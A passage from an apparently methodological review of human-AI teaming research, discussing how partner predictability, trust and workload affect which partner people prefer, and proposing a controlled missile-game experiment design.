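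The experiment also shows that teams can score differently even when their agents are equally skilled. The two good agents did about equally well alone, but people destroyed 10 percentage points more missiles with the predictable one. Anyone who chose it would have given up no performance, and some of the extra trust may have come from the better results. Daronnat and colleagues didn't let people choose a partner, so the second half of each route (the 0.8 and −0.4 in the invented example) remains unknown.

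Trust and workload had a correlation of −0.73 across all the agents, including a perfect one. A poor agent both makes more work for people and gives them good reason to distrust it, so the two ratings would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

### What the measures of trust and workload pick up

Trust ratings can reflect a partner's manner as well as its skill. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people reported more trust in a robot the more often it acknowledged their feelings (a correlation of 0.65), and their ratings seemed to depend more on the tone of the interaction than on success in the task. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 80 people did a search task with a robot that varied in competence and attentiveness, and 68 of them commented on trust in emotional terms, such as feeling that the robot cared. If the predictable partner in a study is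 also the more attentive one, a higher trust rating doesn't show that predictability produced the trust.

Researchers can also observe how much people rely on a partner. Daronnat and colleagues measured how long people took over aiming from the agent. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, participants received judgements about satellite data from an automated system that was right either 67% or 84% of the time, and could review each judgement or let it stand. But trust isn't the only influence on these behaviours. Someone may skip a review because they are busy, or take over aiming because the agent is clearly missing the target.

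The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often average the six ratings. This causes problems in a study of partner choice, because disliking a partner may be enough to make people frustrated, and the performance rating overlaps with the team score. Suppose people rate their frustration 30 points higher on a 100-point scale with one partner, and give both partners the same ratings on everything else. That partner's average workload score is then 5 points higher, although it demands no more work. To test whether workload explains which partner people choose, it would be better to use only the ratings of demand and effort.

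Low workload isn't always a sign of a good partner. It can also be low because people have given up on the partner, as some did with the learned agent in the first Hanabi study. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, the AI version that people felt they could rely on most also had the highest workload score, at 65.2 compared with 61.4 and 55.8 for the others.

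Workload can also change trust when the partner stays the same. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), people built pyramids with a robot and rated it as more dependable in the highest-load tasks than in the lowest-load ones. Within the high-load tasks, however, trust tended to be highest among people who were under relatively little load. Workload can therefore appear to raise trust when tasks are compared but lower it when people are compared. If one partner is tested on a harder task, its trust ratings may differ for that reason alone.

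Physiological signals can measure effort without interrupting the task. In *Teaming with AI*, Qin and Sajda had teams of three share a control task in virtual reality. Some teams included a supposed AI that was really a human expert. People in those teams had wider pupils and blinked more, which the researchers interpret as signs of greater load and stress. But pupils also widen with excitement and in dim light, so pupil size works best alongside other measures.

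Qin and Sajda also trained a model to predict each person's next action from their teammates' earlier behaviour and physiological data. Teams whose actions the model predicted more accurately performed better. This result shows what a computer can predict from such data, but a human teammate may be able to predict much less.

### Better prediction without more trust

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026), in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, ran the same experiment twice, with 42 people each time. A robot arm reached for one of six coloured squares, and participants tapped the square they expected it to reach. A third of them saw eyes on the robot's screen that looked at the target, starting one second before the arm moved. Another third saw an arrow instead, and the rest saw a blank screen.

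The eyes made the robot easier to predict. In the first study, participants took an average of 3.7 seconds to pick the right square with the eyes and 4.4 seconds with the blank screen. In the second, they took 3.6 and 4.1 seconds. But during the first 12 trials, when every cue was correct, trust rose no more with the eyes or arrow than without them. Each group had only 14 people, so the researchers could have missed a small difference. Still, people may not trust a robot more just because they can predict it sooner.

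The effect on workload was inconsistent. Average NASA-TLX scores were higher with the eyes than with the blank screen in the first study (62.8 against 55.5) and lower in the second (56.5 against 66.5). Only the second study gave more than weak evidence of any difference between the groups. A cue can save people from guessing but also gives them another thing to watch, so predictability could raise or lower workload depending on how the researcher produces it.

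As a secondary task, participants also had to remember and pick out a set of shapes in the time left after each prediction. Secondary tasks usually measure spare mental capacity, on the assumption that people do better at them when the main task takes less attention. Here, people who predicted faster also had more time for the shapes, so a better score could reflect extra time instead of spare capacity. Giving everyone the same amount of time for the shapes would separate the two explanations.

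### Control, fairness, blunders and practice

People may want a predictable partner because they can control it. In McDonald and Gonzalez's Overcooked study, seeing a partner's settings raised its rated predictability but not people's enjoyment, while choosing the settings raised both. Enjoyment was also more strongly related to whether the partner seemed to follow its settings when people had chosen them. Each one-point increase in perceived compliance was associated with 0.73 points more enjoyment for the controllable partner and 0.57 for the fixed one. People may therefore be annoyed by a surprising partner partly because it disobeys them.

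Fairness is another possible cause. In the target-catching game of *Human–AI collaboration*, people tended to reject agents whose scores were far from their own (a Bayes factor of 7 with few targets and over 100 with many), and they seemed to mind falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. A partner that keeps to its own half of the screen is easy to predict and also leaves the person plenty to do. To separate predictability from fairness, researchers have to match each player's share of the score as well as the team's total, because a team can make 100 points with 50 from each player or with 70 from the AI and 30 from the person.

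Surprising moves may also be bad ones. In the larger Hanabi study, Siu and colleagues gave players a button to mark their partner's last move as "questionable". In 43% of the marked plays, the AI had enough information to know that the card would fail. In 13% of the marked discards, it had enough information to know that the card was safe to play. People have good reason to dislike such moves even when they expect them. Some of the other clicks may have marked sound moves that people didn't expect, but the button didn't record why players clicked. Researchers could ask after each click whether the move was unexpected, harmful or both. They could also build partners that make the same number of errors of the same size, as Daronnat and colleagues tried to do.

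Finally, a preference may not last, because people can learn to predict a partner that surprises them at first, and can get over a bad experience quickly. Midway through the experiments with the robot eyes, the cues pointed to the wrong square twice in a row. In the first study, average trust among people who saw the eyes fell from 3.75 to 2.36 on a five-point scale, then recovered to 3.39 after another 12 correct trials, which took just over two minutes. If asked to choose a partner just after the errors, people might have chosen differently than they would have two minutes later.

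### A design that separates the causes

A version of the missile game could avoid most of these problems. Suppose the person and an AI partner each have their own gun and shoot down different missiles. The predictable partner shoots missiles from left to right, and the unpredictable one shoots them in random order. Both partners hit the same share of missiles and leave the same number of points for the person to win, and the person can't give either of them orders.

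In half of the rounds, the person also has to remember a six-digit number. The two partners and two levels of workload make four combinations, and everyone practises all of them. *Criticisms of Mediation* notes that assigning the mediator at random, as well as the treatment, makes hidden common causes unlikely, but that mediators are hard to manipulate. The six-digit number makes this possible for workload, at least for the part that comes from outside the partnership. There is no equally simple way to give people a set amount of trust.

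A pilot group provides the average team score for each combination. If the averages are 104, 98, 96 and 86, the researcher changes them by −4, +2, +4 and +14 points, so that participants can expect 100 in every case, and tells them so. After practice, participants rate their trust and workload. Only then does the researcher announce that they will choose what to play next, using price lists like those in the previous section. Here is an invented result, showing how many points people would give up to avoid the unpredictable partner with a number to remember:

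| | Number to remember | No number |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable partner | 0 | 3 |
| Predictable partner | 6 | 7 |

Predictability is worth 6 points to people when they have to remember a number and 4 points (7 − 3) when they don't. The memory task alone can't explain either figure, because it is the same for both partners. The 2-point difference suggests that people value predictability partly because it saves attention, which they have less of when they are busy.

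The diagonal comparison shows how much of the value doesn't depend on workload. People would give up 6 − 3 = 3 points to work with the predictable partner while remembering a number, rather than with the unpredictable partner and no number. If they rate the workload of the two combinations about equally, lower workload can't account for those 3 points. If the ratings differ, the researcher can lengthen or shorten the number until the ratings match.

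Each step has a cost:

| Step | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the memory task separately from the partner | Outside workload that happens to differ between partners | Twice as many combinations to practise |
| Equalise expected scores and announce them | Choosing a partner for a higher score, or because of a mistaken belief about the scores | A pilot group, and no measure of predictability's instrumental value |
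| Use partners that people can't command or override | A wish for control | Less resemblance to many workplaces, and no way to measure reliance by how often people take over |
| Match the partners' hit rates and the person's share of the points | Visible blunders and unfair shares | Fewer possible partner designs |
| Collect trust ratings before announcing the choice | People adjusting their ratings to justify the choice | The questions may make people think more about trust, so some participants should skip them |
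| Repeat the choice after more practice | A dislike that fades with familiarity | A longer session and more tired participants |

As a manipulation check, the researcher should stop the game before each choice and ask the participant which missile the partner will take next. Angelopoulos and colleagues' questionnaire has nine statements about predictability, but their experiment suggests that these also measure other qualities. Whether the robot explained itself accounted for more of the variation in predictability scores (12%) than how predictable its behaviour was (7%), after allowing for the other factors.

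The manipulation check is especially useful when people choose a second time. Nobody can learn to predict a partner that picks at random, so if people would give up fewer points after practice, they have probably just got used to being surprised. A third partner with a rule people could discover, such as always taking the fastest missile, would show whether people would give up fewer points as they learn to predict it.

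If each combination takes 4.5 minutes, as in the original missile game, four combinations take 18 minutes. A second round of practice brings the total to 36 minutes, and any ratings or price lists add more time. A researcher who needs a shorter study could drop the second round and limit the conclusion to new partnerships, but should keep the announced scores and the manipulation check.
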